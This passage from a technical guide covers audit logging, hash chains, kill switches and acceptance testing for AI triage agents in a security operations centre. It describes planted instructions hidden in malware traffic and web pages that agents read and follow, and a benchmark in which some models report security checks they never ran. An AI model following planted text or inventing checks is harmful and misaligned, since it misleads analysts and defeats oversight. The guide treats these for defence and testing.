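IANS's *Security Leaders Call for Agent Identity Controls and Human Oversight* (2026), a report from the Black Hat security conference, advises organisations to automate high-volume, reversible tasks and keep human approval for high-risk actions. Canale would similarly limit automatic action to a narrow set of cases with high confidence and a small blast radius.

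For the accounts workstation, the agent could have permission to block only its connection to the unknown address, for at most 12 hours. If the address belongs to an update server, the workstation gets its updates up to 12 hours late. If it belongs to an attacker, the malware loses that route to its operator within about a minute, even at night. Malware with a second address could still get through, so the agent should at the same time ask the analyst on call to decide whether to isolate the workstation fully.

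## Recording inputs, outputs and actions

The agent may already have blocked the workstation's connection to the unknown address by the time the on-call analyst opens the case. The analyst has to decide what to do next, and a manager may later ask whether the block was justified. Both need to know what input the agent received, what it produced and requested, what the policy gate allowed, what the software then did, and under whose authority.

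Many organisations cannot fully account for what their agents do. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. In another 2026 survey, covered in SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, 46% of organisations could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days. Both surveys rely on respondents' assessments of their own systems, so the share with complete logs may be lower than these figures suggest.

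### What to record

| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | The full input to each model call, including the instructions and every retrieved record, with its source |
| What did it produce? | The model's complete output, plus the model's version and settings |
| What did it request? | The tool or action, with its exact arguments |
| What did the gate allow? | The decision, the version of the rules, and the inventory data the gate used |
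| What happened? | The command that ran and the target system's response |
| Under whose authority? | The agent's account, the key for the case, and the approver, if any |

Each entry also needs a time, a case number and a link to the entry that led to it. The team has to keep old versions of its rules and instructions, because someone who examines a May decision in August needs the versions used in May. Compliance guidance that Jing cites says each entry should also include the classification of the data the agent accessed, and that software should write the entry when the event happens rather than reconstruct it when the case closes.

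A vendor's standard monitoring may cover only part of what a SOC needs to record. According to Clinton, Claude Cowork can send a SIEM the name of each tool the agent calls, the parameters, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and the user and session. That list doesn't include the tool's result or the rule that allowed the call, so a SOC may have to record those itself.

For the accounts workstation, the log could contain these entries:

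| No. | Time | Event | Contents | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14:02 | Model input | Beaconing alert for ACCT-WS-07, instructions version 12, full text in file 4127-a | Agent's account |
| 2 | 02:14:04 | Model output | Model version, temperature 0; asks for the workstation's connections to 203.0.113.45 | Agent's account |
| 3 | 02:14:05 | Tool result | 144 records, full text in file 4127-b, added to the model's input | Key for case 4127 |
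| 4 | 02:14:09 | Model output | Verdict "malicious"; asks to block the connection for 12 hours and isolate the machine for 4 | Agent's account |
| 5 | 02:14:09 | Gate decision | Inventory copy from 02:00 lists an ordinary machine; block allowed, isolation sent to an analyst | Rules version 31 |
| 6 | 02:14:10 | Action started | Block from ACCT-WS-07 to 203.0.113.45, expires 14:14:10 | Rules version 31 |
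| 7 | 02:14:12 | Action result | Firewall confirms the block | Firewall |
| 8 | 02:31:40 | Approval | Isolate ACCT-WS-07, device ID 88213, for 4 hours; one use, expires 02:41:40 | Named analyst |
| 9 | 02:31:52 | Action started | Isolation command sent, approval marked as used | Entry 8 |
| 10 | 02:31:55 | Action result | Management software confirms the isolation | Management software |

The software writes entry 6 before it contacts the firewall and entry 7 afterwards. If it crashes in between, the log has a start with no result, so staff know to check the firewall. If it can't write entry 6, it should refuse to act. Otherwise, an attacker who fills the log's disk can keep the agent's actions out of the record. Jing tested 32 deliberately broken conditions, including an unwritable log, and the gate refused to act in 87.5% of them.

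Shah and Kathrotia examined how much the choice of logged fields matters. In November 2026 they described a logging layer that records everything that moves into or out of a model's input, its memory and the systems it acts on. They tested it on 240 simulated multi-step runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault, such as the agent reusing an approval after a rollback. They tried to trace each fault to the step that caused it.

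| Records available | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|
| Standard trace format (OpenTelemetry) | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full records without the links from each input to its source | 48.3% |
| Full records | 98.3% |

Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that their own records were designed to capture, so a SOC shouldn't expect 98.3% on its own incidents. The third row is the most useful because it suggests that a log of correct commands and results is of limited help if nobody can tell which text led to them. Shah and Kathrotia also cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and the checker wrongly flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

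### The model's explanation and the record

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the SOC should store that text. Anthropic's staff saw in such text why their incident-response agent had asked another agent for a fix. But the text is model output and may not match what the agent did. Suppose the agent writes in its summary for the workstation that it confirmed the program was unsigned. Entries 1 to 4 contain no signature check, so either the 144 records included the signer or the claim is false. The analyst can open file 4127-b to check.

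In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the software around the model writes every record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Text planted by an attacker can also influence the model's explanation, but it can't change the software's record of which search it ran.

Rerunning the model doesn't show what the agent originally decided either, because the same input can produce a different verdict. If a rerun in August classifies the beacon as benign, the agent may still have classified it differently in May. A full log shows what happened because it contains the original input and output. An engineer can still check the gate's decision by rerunning it, because its rules are fixed. Given the request in entry 4, rules version 31 and the saved inventory data, the gate should reach the decision in entry 5. If it doesn't, there is a bug or someone has altered the log.

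The entries also help distinguish between possible causes of harm. If isolating the workstation stopped payroll, entry 5 would show that the error was in the inventory, which listed the workstation as ordinary. Improving the model's instructions would not have prevented the harm.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

An attacker who takes over the agent will want to erase the evidence. The log should therefore be append-only, meaning that the software can add entries but can't change or remove them. It should be stored on a separate system that the agent's account can't administer.

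A hash chain helps people detect changes by someone who gets around that restriction. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, ‖ joins two pieces of text, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h₀ is a fixed starting value.

A toy hash function shows how hash chaining works. It adds up the letters of an entry (a = 1, b = 2 and so on), adds seven times the previous hash, and keeps the last two digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is set to 0. In the example log, the agent requested an isolation, the gate refused it, and the software escalated the case to an analyst. Someone later changes "refuse" to "allow".

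| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Text after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | 05 | request | 05 |
| 2 | refuse | 09 | allow | 98 |
| 3 | escalate | 29 | escalate | 52 |

For the original second entry, the letters add up to 74, and 7 × 5 + 74 = 109, which gives 09. After the change, the result is 98, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. If the intruder also replaces the stored 09 with 98, the third entry no longer matches. The intruder would then have to replace every later hash, and the chain would end in 52. If the software regularly copies the latest hash to another system that the intruder can't reach, comparing the 52 with the 29 stored there reveals the change.

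Many words have the same letter total, so it is easy to find a second text with the same hash under the toy function. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

Shah and Kathrotia describe Agent Flight Recorder, a system that chains agent actions in this way and can publish its checkpoints on a public ledger. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries, and added only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

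A hash chain protects only the entries that the software writes to the log. If the agent blocks an address through a tool that nobody connected to the log, the log will omit the block, but the chain will still be intact. If faulty software records an approval that no analyst gave, the chain will preserve the false entry. Someone can also delete the last few entries and leave a valid, shorter chain, unless another system holds a recent hash and the number of entries. Shah and Kathrotia leave unlogged channels as an open problem, and they assume that no operator can rewrite the store.

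Comparing the agent's log with records kept by other systems reduces these gaps. If the firewall lists 12 blocks by the agent's account this week and the agent's log lists 11, the log is missing one. The comparison would also expose a block that the agent's log records but the firewall never made.

### Records lost to simultaneous writes

Logs can also lose entries without an attacker. Jing's system kept its log in one shared file. The log had an entry for every step in the main benchmark, which ran one case at a time. Jing then had several programs write to the file at once.

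| Simultaneous writers | Records lost before the fix | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The test also left 12 damaged lines, which the log-reading software skipped without a warning. Jing fixed the loss with a lock that lets only one program write at a time. Each program also writes its record in a single operation and waits until the record is on the disk. After these changes, no records went missing in five repetitions at each setting, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

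The loss rates come from one file format on one Windows computer, and a database built for simultaneous writers should not lose records this way. But a SOC agent that investigates several alerts at once also writes records simultaneously, and a test with one alert at a time won't reveal the fault. A hash chain makes the lock necessary anyway, because each entry needs the hash of the one before it, and without the lock two programs writing at the same moment could both build on the same entry.

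Long logs slow down the gate if it has to search them for approvals. With 50,000 lines, Jing's first version took 164 milliseconds to find a recent approval and 676 to find the oldest record. Reading backwards from the end cut the time for a recent approval to 0.83 milliseconds, but finding the oldest record still took 228. Jing estimates that a system with a few hundred decisions a day reaches 50,000 lines in a month or two. A SOC with 24,000 alerts a day and ten entries per alert would reach that length in five hours, so it needs an indexed database.

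### The costs of a full log

#### Secrets and personal data

A log of everything the agent read duplicates the most sensitive parts of the SIEM, including any password an employee typed into the wrong field. If the SOC redacts text before the model receives it, the log can store the redacted version, which is also an accurate record of the model's input. The SOC also needs to decide whether to log prompts. Clinton notes that Claude Cowork includes prompt text in its monitoring stream by default, whereas Claude Code does so only if the customer opts in. He advises customers to settle privacy and retention questions before turning the stream on.

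Fatouros and colleagues propose storing references to sensitive evidence instead of copies where feasible. This limits how far the data spreads, but a reference is useless once the SIEM deletes the original. Shah and Kathrotia keep the full text in a separate encrypted or access-controlled store and put only a hash of it in the log entry. The SOC can then delete the text on schedule without breaking the chain, because the chain covers only the hash. They also suggest using a secret key to hash fixed identifiers in the entries, such as the ID of a piece of text. A SOC should treat usernames the same way, since plain hashes of guessable values offer little protection.

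#### Planted text that lasts

The log also preserves whatever the attacker wrote. If the malware on the workstation sends a user agent string written like a note from the security team, that string goes into file 4127-b. A second agent that summarises the week's cases may read it there and follow it, even though the first agent did not. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test with a similar effect, in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites.

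They propose that software label each piece of text with its source and level of trust as soon as a tool returns it. The label has to be kept outside the text, because in the replay study they cite, one planted line with a false source defeated a simple check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. A SOC can go further and let a summarising agent read only the typed fields, such as the verdict and the gate's decision, and not the stored files.

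#### Storage and retention

The entries themselves take little space. They averaged 524 bytes in Shah and Kathrotia's test, so 24,000 alerts with ten entries each would produce about 126 megabytes a day. Storing the full text, at 40 kilobytes per alert, would add nearly a gigabyte a day. Most SOCs can afford that, so privacy is a better reason than cost to delete the text early.

Logs should be kept for longer than an investigation is likely to take. Clinton cites a report by the Ponemon Institute in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. A SOC that keeps its logs for 30 days would often lose the evidence before finishing the case. A reasonable starting point is to keep the full text for six months and the log entries for a year, and to suspend deletion for any case under investigation. Corrections should be new entries that point to the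 old ones, as Fatouros and colleagues propose, so that the original mistake stays visible.

#### Logs that nobody reads

Nobody will read 240,000 log entries a day. In the survey that SecureWorld covers, only 32% of organisations could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes. Another 55% needed hours and manual work, 8% would notice only at a scheduled review, and 4% would find out only after the action caused measurable harm.

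Software can do the first reading with a few fixed checks:

- an action with no gate decision that allowed it
- an action that started but has no result
- an approval that the software used more than once
- a missing entry number or a damaged line
- several refused requests in one case

A person then reviews the cases these checks flag. A wrong verdict can pass all five checks, because an agent that misreads the evidence still leaves a normal record.

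### Which laws require logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime, but as of December 2026 that duty does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

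Even then, most SOC agents will probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act counts AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk if it is a safety component, but ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* states that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page places a system that closely resembles a triage agent out of scope. That system watches an electricity grid's communication networks, identifies suspicious activity and alerts security staff.

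A SOC should get legal advice before using an agent that can isolate machines in a power station's control network, because a wrong isolation could endanger people. The system in the European Commission's example, by contrast, only raises alerts and works independently of the systems that control the physical grid. The amended definition of a safety component, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes components whose failure endangers people or property. It is unclear how a court would weigh this definition against the exception for cybersecurity. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

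The other use is monitoring staff. Annex III covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. An agent that investigates one beaconing workstation is unlikely to count, but one that scores employees as possible insider threats is much more likely to. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the draft guidelines give the employment category a broad interpretation. A system listed in Annex III can avoid the high-risk label if it does only minor or preparatory work, unless it profiles people.

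Banks and other financial firms in the EU are already subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Article 17 of that act requires them to manage and record IT incidents, but not to record every model call. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns human oversight of high-risk systems. Neither article requires an append-only audit log, although Fatouros and colleagues argue that they do. A log like the one for the workstation would still make the incident records much easier to produce.

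The EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets no fixed period for security logs, but it lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as the purpose for processing it requires. The SOC therefore has to write down why it keeps the agent's inputs for six months, and delete them when that period ends.

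## Testing the restrictions before and after deployment

A SOC should test the restrictions before it gives the agent any authority and again whenever something relevant changes, because logs only show whether the restrictions held in past cases.

There are few published tests to copy. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* reports that many claims about safe autonomous operations cannot be falsified because the evidence is missing. The survey behind that report, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed 13 systems that use language models to run networks or cloud services. Eight only read data. The other five could propose or make limited changes, but none had a test of the whole chain from proposal through independent check and execution to rollback.

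### What to measure

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | Attacks whose alerts the agent closed, every one | All attacks that raised an alert |
| Needless escalations | Harmless alerts the agent sent to an analyst | All harmless alerts |
| Forbidden actions executed | Forbidden requests that changed or revealed something | All forbidden requests attempted |
| Valid actions refused | Legitimate requests the software refused | All legitimate requests |
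| Missing log entries | Actions in other systems' records that the agent's log lacks | All the agent's actions in those records |
| Delay | Time from alert to verdict, and from request to result | Median and slowest 5% |

The last column matters because, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out, nobody can assess a reported 0% without its denominator. The survey also recommends counting attempted and executed violations separately. If the agent attempts ten forbidden actions and the gate blocks them all, the gate works but the model or its prompt needs attention.

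A team has to read the measures together, since an agent that does nothing never executes a forbidden action. The share of alerts closed is especially misleading on its own, because closing a real attack raises it just as much as closing a false alarm. Overall accuracy can also hide missed attacks. In one test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 34 of 35 alerts correctly, or 97.1%, but its one error was on one of the five real attacks. Five attacks are too few to estimate how often it misclassifies them, but an agent that closed all 35 alerts would have scored 85.7% while missing every attack.

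Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports a related warning from Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that analysts have a reason to dismiss alerts as false positives if managers count tickets processed or the time taken to close them. An engineer who adjusts an agent's prompt to improve the same numbers could unintentionally cause the agent to dismiss alerts too.

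### Elastic's benchmark of models

Elastic, which sells a SIEM with a built-in agent, publishes a benchmark that can help a team choose a model to test. The benchmark simulates an intrusion in which a legitimate-looking program on a Windows machine loads a malicious file. The file has the hash of EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus products flag by design, so the correct answer stays the same.

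Every model runs the same agent with the same tools and data and answers 21 prompts, three for each of seven kinds of task. Software records every tool call and hides the models' names before a judge scores the work from 1 to 10.

The benchmark's records show that some models report a verdict from VirusTotal, a reputation service that combines many antivirus engines, without having queried it. The final answer alone would not reveal this. Elastic gives such an answer at most 6 points but advises against a model only at 5 points or below, so a model could in principle invent the check every time and still avoid the warning. A SOC should count an invented check as a failure even if the verdict is right. Software can catch many invented checks by comparing each check named in a verdict with the tool calls in the log.

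The current scores from Elastic include these:

| Model | Alert analysis | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 3 | 1 |

A newer model can score lower than an older one, but each score is based on three prompts about one incident, so small differences mean little. Since a July version of Elastic's table, GPT-5.2's score for alert analysis has fallen from 8 to 4, while Kimi K2.6's has risen from 0 to 7. It is unclear whether the models, the agent or the test changed.

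Elastic uses the results to choose models for its customers and benefits if its agent looks capable, though it does publish poor scores. The larger limitation for a SOC is that the incident is a real attack, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model escalates harmless alerts. It also doesn't test restrictions.

### The acceptance procedure

#### Step 1: Replay past incidents

The team first runs the agent on recorded incidents whose causes the team already knows. A test SIEM receives the old logs in order, with the original timestamps, so the agent can search them as it would have at the time. Software records the agent's action requests without carrying them out. The ALERT-BENCH test set in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* works in much the same way and keeps the correct answers where the agent can't reach them.

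A SOC that tests an agent on past incidents has to take care to hide the answers from it. Old tickets contain the analysts' verdicts, so the agent must not be able to search them. Reputation services are harder to deal with, because an address that nobody had reported on the day of the attack may have dozens of reports now. The team should use lookups saved at the time of the attack, if it has them.

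The replay needs real attacks caught by each detection rule the agent will handle. If a rule has never caught one, the team can simulate an attack on a test machine.

#### Step 2: Run beside analysts without authority

Next, the agent receives live alerts and records its verdicts and requests, but can't close or change anything. Analysts work as usual without seeing its verdicts. When the agent and an analyst disagree, a second analyst decides which verdict is right without knowing which one came from the agent. The second analyst should also check some cases where they agree, because both may have missed the same attack.

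A small test shows why the analysts shouldn't see the agent's work first. Banstola and colleagues processed eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with their agent. The agent cut the average time by 56% on the four tickets where it came second, but by only 4% on the four where it came first. One of those last four tickets needed slow manual decoding, but the gap probably arose mainly because the researchers already knew each case the second time.

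#### Step 3: Attempt forbidden reads and writes

An engineer then tries to break the rules, using targets that nobody depends on. For the workstation agent, these could be a payroll table of invented names, an ordinary test machine, and a spare virtual machine labeled Tier 0 in the inventory.

| Request | Expected result | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invented payroll table | Refused | The database's access records |
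| Isolate the Tier 0 test machine | Refused | The machine still answers |
| Isolate the ordinary test machine with a valid approval | Carried out | The machine is offline |
| Repeat that request with the same approval | Refused | The management software's records |
| Block a test address for 13 hours when the limit is 12 | Refused | The firewall's list of blocks |

The third request should succeed, which rules out a broken connection as the reason the others failed. The engineer checks the target systems because the agent's reply may be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) similarly treats the moment a write executes and changes the data as the event to observe.

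The engineer should send each request directly to the gate from the agent's account, then plant instructions in a log field to try to get the agent to make the same request. The direct requests are necessary because a model that follows policy may never test the gate. Lazer and colleagues report that all 12 of their prototype triage agent's actions complied with policy in a test of six alerts. This suggests that the model follows policy, but it doesn't show that the policy layer would have stopped a forbidden action.

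#### Step 4: Break the supporting systems

The gate depends on its rules, the log and the asset list. The team breaks one of these at a time in a test copy of the system.

| What to break | How | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Policy file | Delete it, damage it, or replace it with last month's version | The gate refuses every action |
| Log store | Fill its disk, then cut its connection | No action starts |
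| Asset list | Empty it, then supply a copy that is two days old | Disruptive actions stop or go to an analyst |

The old files are the hardest cases because their format is valid and the software can still read them. The gate therefore needs a maximum age for the asset list and a separately stored record of the current policy version.

The test should also check that, when the agent stops, the alert still reaches an analyst and someone gets a warning. Otherwise, a full disk could cause a missed attack. Once the team restores the broken part, the agent shouldn't carry out hours-old requests. These faults are worth testing even in a careful design, since Jing's gate did not refuse requests under some faults.

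#### Step 5: Use the off switch

The off switch should disable the agent's accounts and keys from outside the agent, rather than rely on a message asking the model to stop. The team should test the switch while the agent has several cases open and a helper agent is running, then measure the time from triggering the switch to the last action in the firewall's and SIEM's own records. The person on call at night should run the test at least once, without help from the engineer who built the switch.

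Switching off the agent does not undo its earlier actions. A 12-hour block expires on its own, but someone may have to lift an isolation, so the switch should also list the actions still in force.

If software undoes bad changes automatically, the team should test it on good changes too. The survey gives an example with 20 harmful changes and 20 healthy ones. If the software reverses 18 of the harmful changes and 2 of the healthy ones, the overall rollback rate is 50%, which is almost useless for judging the software. The useful figures are the separate rollback rates, 90% for harmful changes and 10% for healthy ones.

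#### Step 6: Grant one action at a time

The SOC can now let the agent take one action, such as blocking a workstation's connection to an unknown address. The team should start with one detection rule and perhaps 30 workstations, and keep sending requests for all other machines to analysts. If something goes wrong, the team knows which permission to examine.

Before granting a permission, the accountable person writes down what result would justify extending it and what result would end it. Each new permission also requires testing the agent with forbidden requests again, because the permission may let it trigger other programs, such as the old playbook that reads ticket labels.

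### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the agent makes no forbidden request in n independent trials. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Physical AI* (2026), a robotics survey, gives the same formula for trials with no failures. Drug researchers use the 3/n version when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

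| Clean trials | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To show that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At 20 requests a day, that would take more than four years, and a single failure would raise the required number of trials to about 47,000.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind. By her method, 520 trials without a failure favour a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14. But they favour a rate of one in 20,000 over one in 10,000 by a factor of less than 1.03, so a test of that size barely distinguishes between rates that low.

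The bound also depends on the trials resembling the agent's real work. An attacker chooses the input most likely to make the agent fail, so 300 trials without a failure on ordinary alerts are little evidence of how it will handle a cleverly planted instruction.

#### Repeated runs of one case

Running 60 alerts five times each produces 300 results but not 300 independent trials. If the agent handles an alert correctly once, it will probably do so again, because the evidence is the same. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

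n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per alert, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same alert. With n = 300, m = 5 and ρ = 0.8, the effective sample size is about 71 and the upper bound is 4.1% instead of 1%. If every run is clean, ρ can't be estimated from the data, so it is safer to count each alert as one trial, for 60 in total. By the same rule, 300 clean runs of a single alert count as one trial, with an upper bound of 95%.

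*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of tests of code-writing models, recommends running each problem two or three times in a pilot, then spending the remaining budget on more problems. A SOC still needs to run the same alerts repeatedly to measure how often verdicts change, but it needs different alerts to estimate an error rate.

#### Testing a hard rule

A team can often test every combination of inputs to the policy gate, because the gate is ordinary software with few inputs. With six actions, three kinds of target (ordinary, Tier 0 and unlisted), an approval that is valid or not, and monitoring that stays reachable or not, there are 72 combinations. Software can test them all in seconds after every change. The team has to estimate the model's failure rate from a sample, because nobody can list all the inputs that might mislead it.

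The gate fails testing if it gives even one wrong result. Running the same test 300 times is useful only if timing matters, as it does when several programs write to the log at once. Testing edge cases is more useful, such as an approval that expired a second ago or the same address written in different ways. Passing all 72 tests shows that the rules work as written, but not that the inventory is correct or that the agent has no way around the gate.

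### When to test again

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or its settings | Replay, running beside analysts, planted instructions |
| Prompt | Replay, planted instructions |
| Tool | Forbidden requests, faults, off switch |
| Permission or gate rule | Every rule combination, forbidden requests, replay of past requests |
| Asset data | Rule tests on the machines that changed, and a check of their labels |

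Switching to a new model requires the most thorough retest, even if the agent's permissions stay the same, as the upgrade of Anthropic's incident-response agent showed. To detect unannounced changes by the provider, the SOC can run perhaps 50 stored alerts through the agent every day and check whether more verdicts change than expected from its repeat-run test.

A team can use old logs to predict only some effects of a new gate rule. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gates that end the agent's run from gates that refuse an action and let the agent try again. Old logs already show everything up to the point where a gate would end the run, but they don't show what the agent would do after a refusal that lets it try again.

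In sandbox tests, researchers could not decide from a log of 7,200 runs whether to adopt either of two retry gates. For each gate, they then restored the saved state of only the runs it would have blocked and let the agent continue from there. This led to the same decisions as live testing, with half the agent calls. Gates in a SOC usually refuse one request and let the agent continue, so the software should save the agent's state whenever the agent makes a request that a stricter rule might refuse.

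The log also has to record when harm occurred. If it records only that a run ended badly, nobody can tell whether a new rule would have stopped the agent in time. In one comparison, leaving out the timing raised the upper limit on harm by as much as 2.5 times. Replay also becomes unreliable if a change to a tool goes unrecorded or if the new prompt mentions the gate.

### When to narrow authority again

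Analysts can look for missed attacks by reviewing a random sample of the alerts the agent closed. If they review 20 a day for 15 days and find no attacks among the 300, attacks probably make up less than 1% of closed alerts. That sample is too small to show that the share is below one in 10,000, so the SOC should also run harmless test attacks, such as a program on a test machine that contacts a test address every ten minutes.

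Some findings should reduce the agent's authority at once:

- **The agent executes a forbidden action, or an action is missing from the log.** It loses all write access until someone finds the cause.
- **It closed every alert from a real attack.** It stops closing alerts from the detection rules involved.
- **It makes two wrong blocks in a month.** Every block needs approval again.
- **The asset list is too old or fails a check.** Disruptive actions go to an analyst.
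- **Verdicts on the stored alerts change more than usual.** The agent goes back to working without authority while the team investigates.

Other signs need investigation first. If the share of alerts closed rises suddenly, the agent may have started closing alerts without checking them properly, or a faulty detection rule may be producing more false alarms. A series of refused requests could result from an attack, a bad prompt or a rule that is too strict.

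Where software can detect the problem, it should automatically reduce the agent's authority. Only a person should restore that authority, after repeating the relevant tests. Until then, analysts handle the extra alerts, and they may be out of practice. The survey suggests regular manual exercises to preserve their skills. A SOC could combine these exercises with the off-switch test by working one shift each quarter without the agent.
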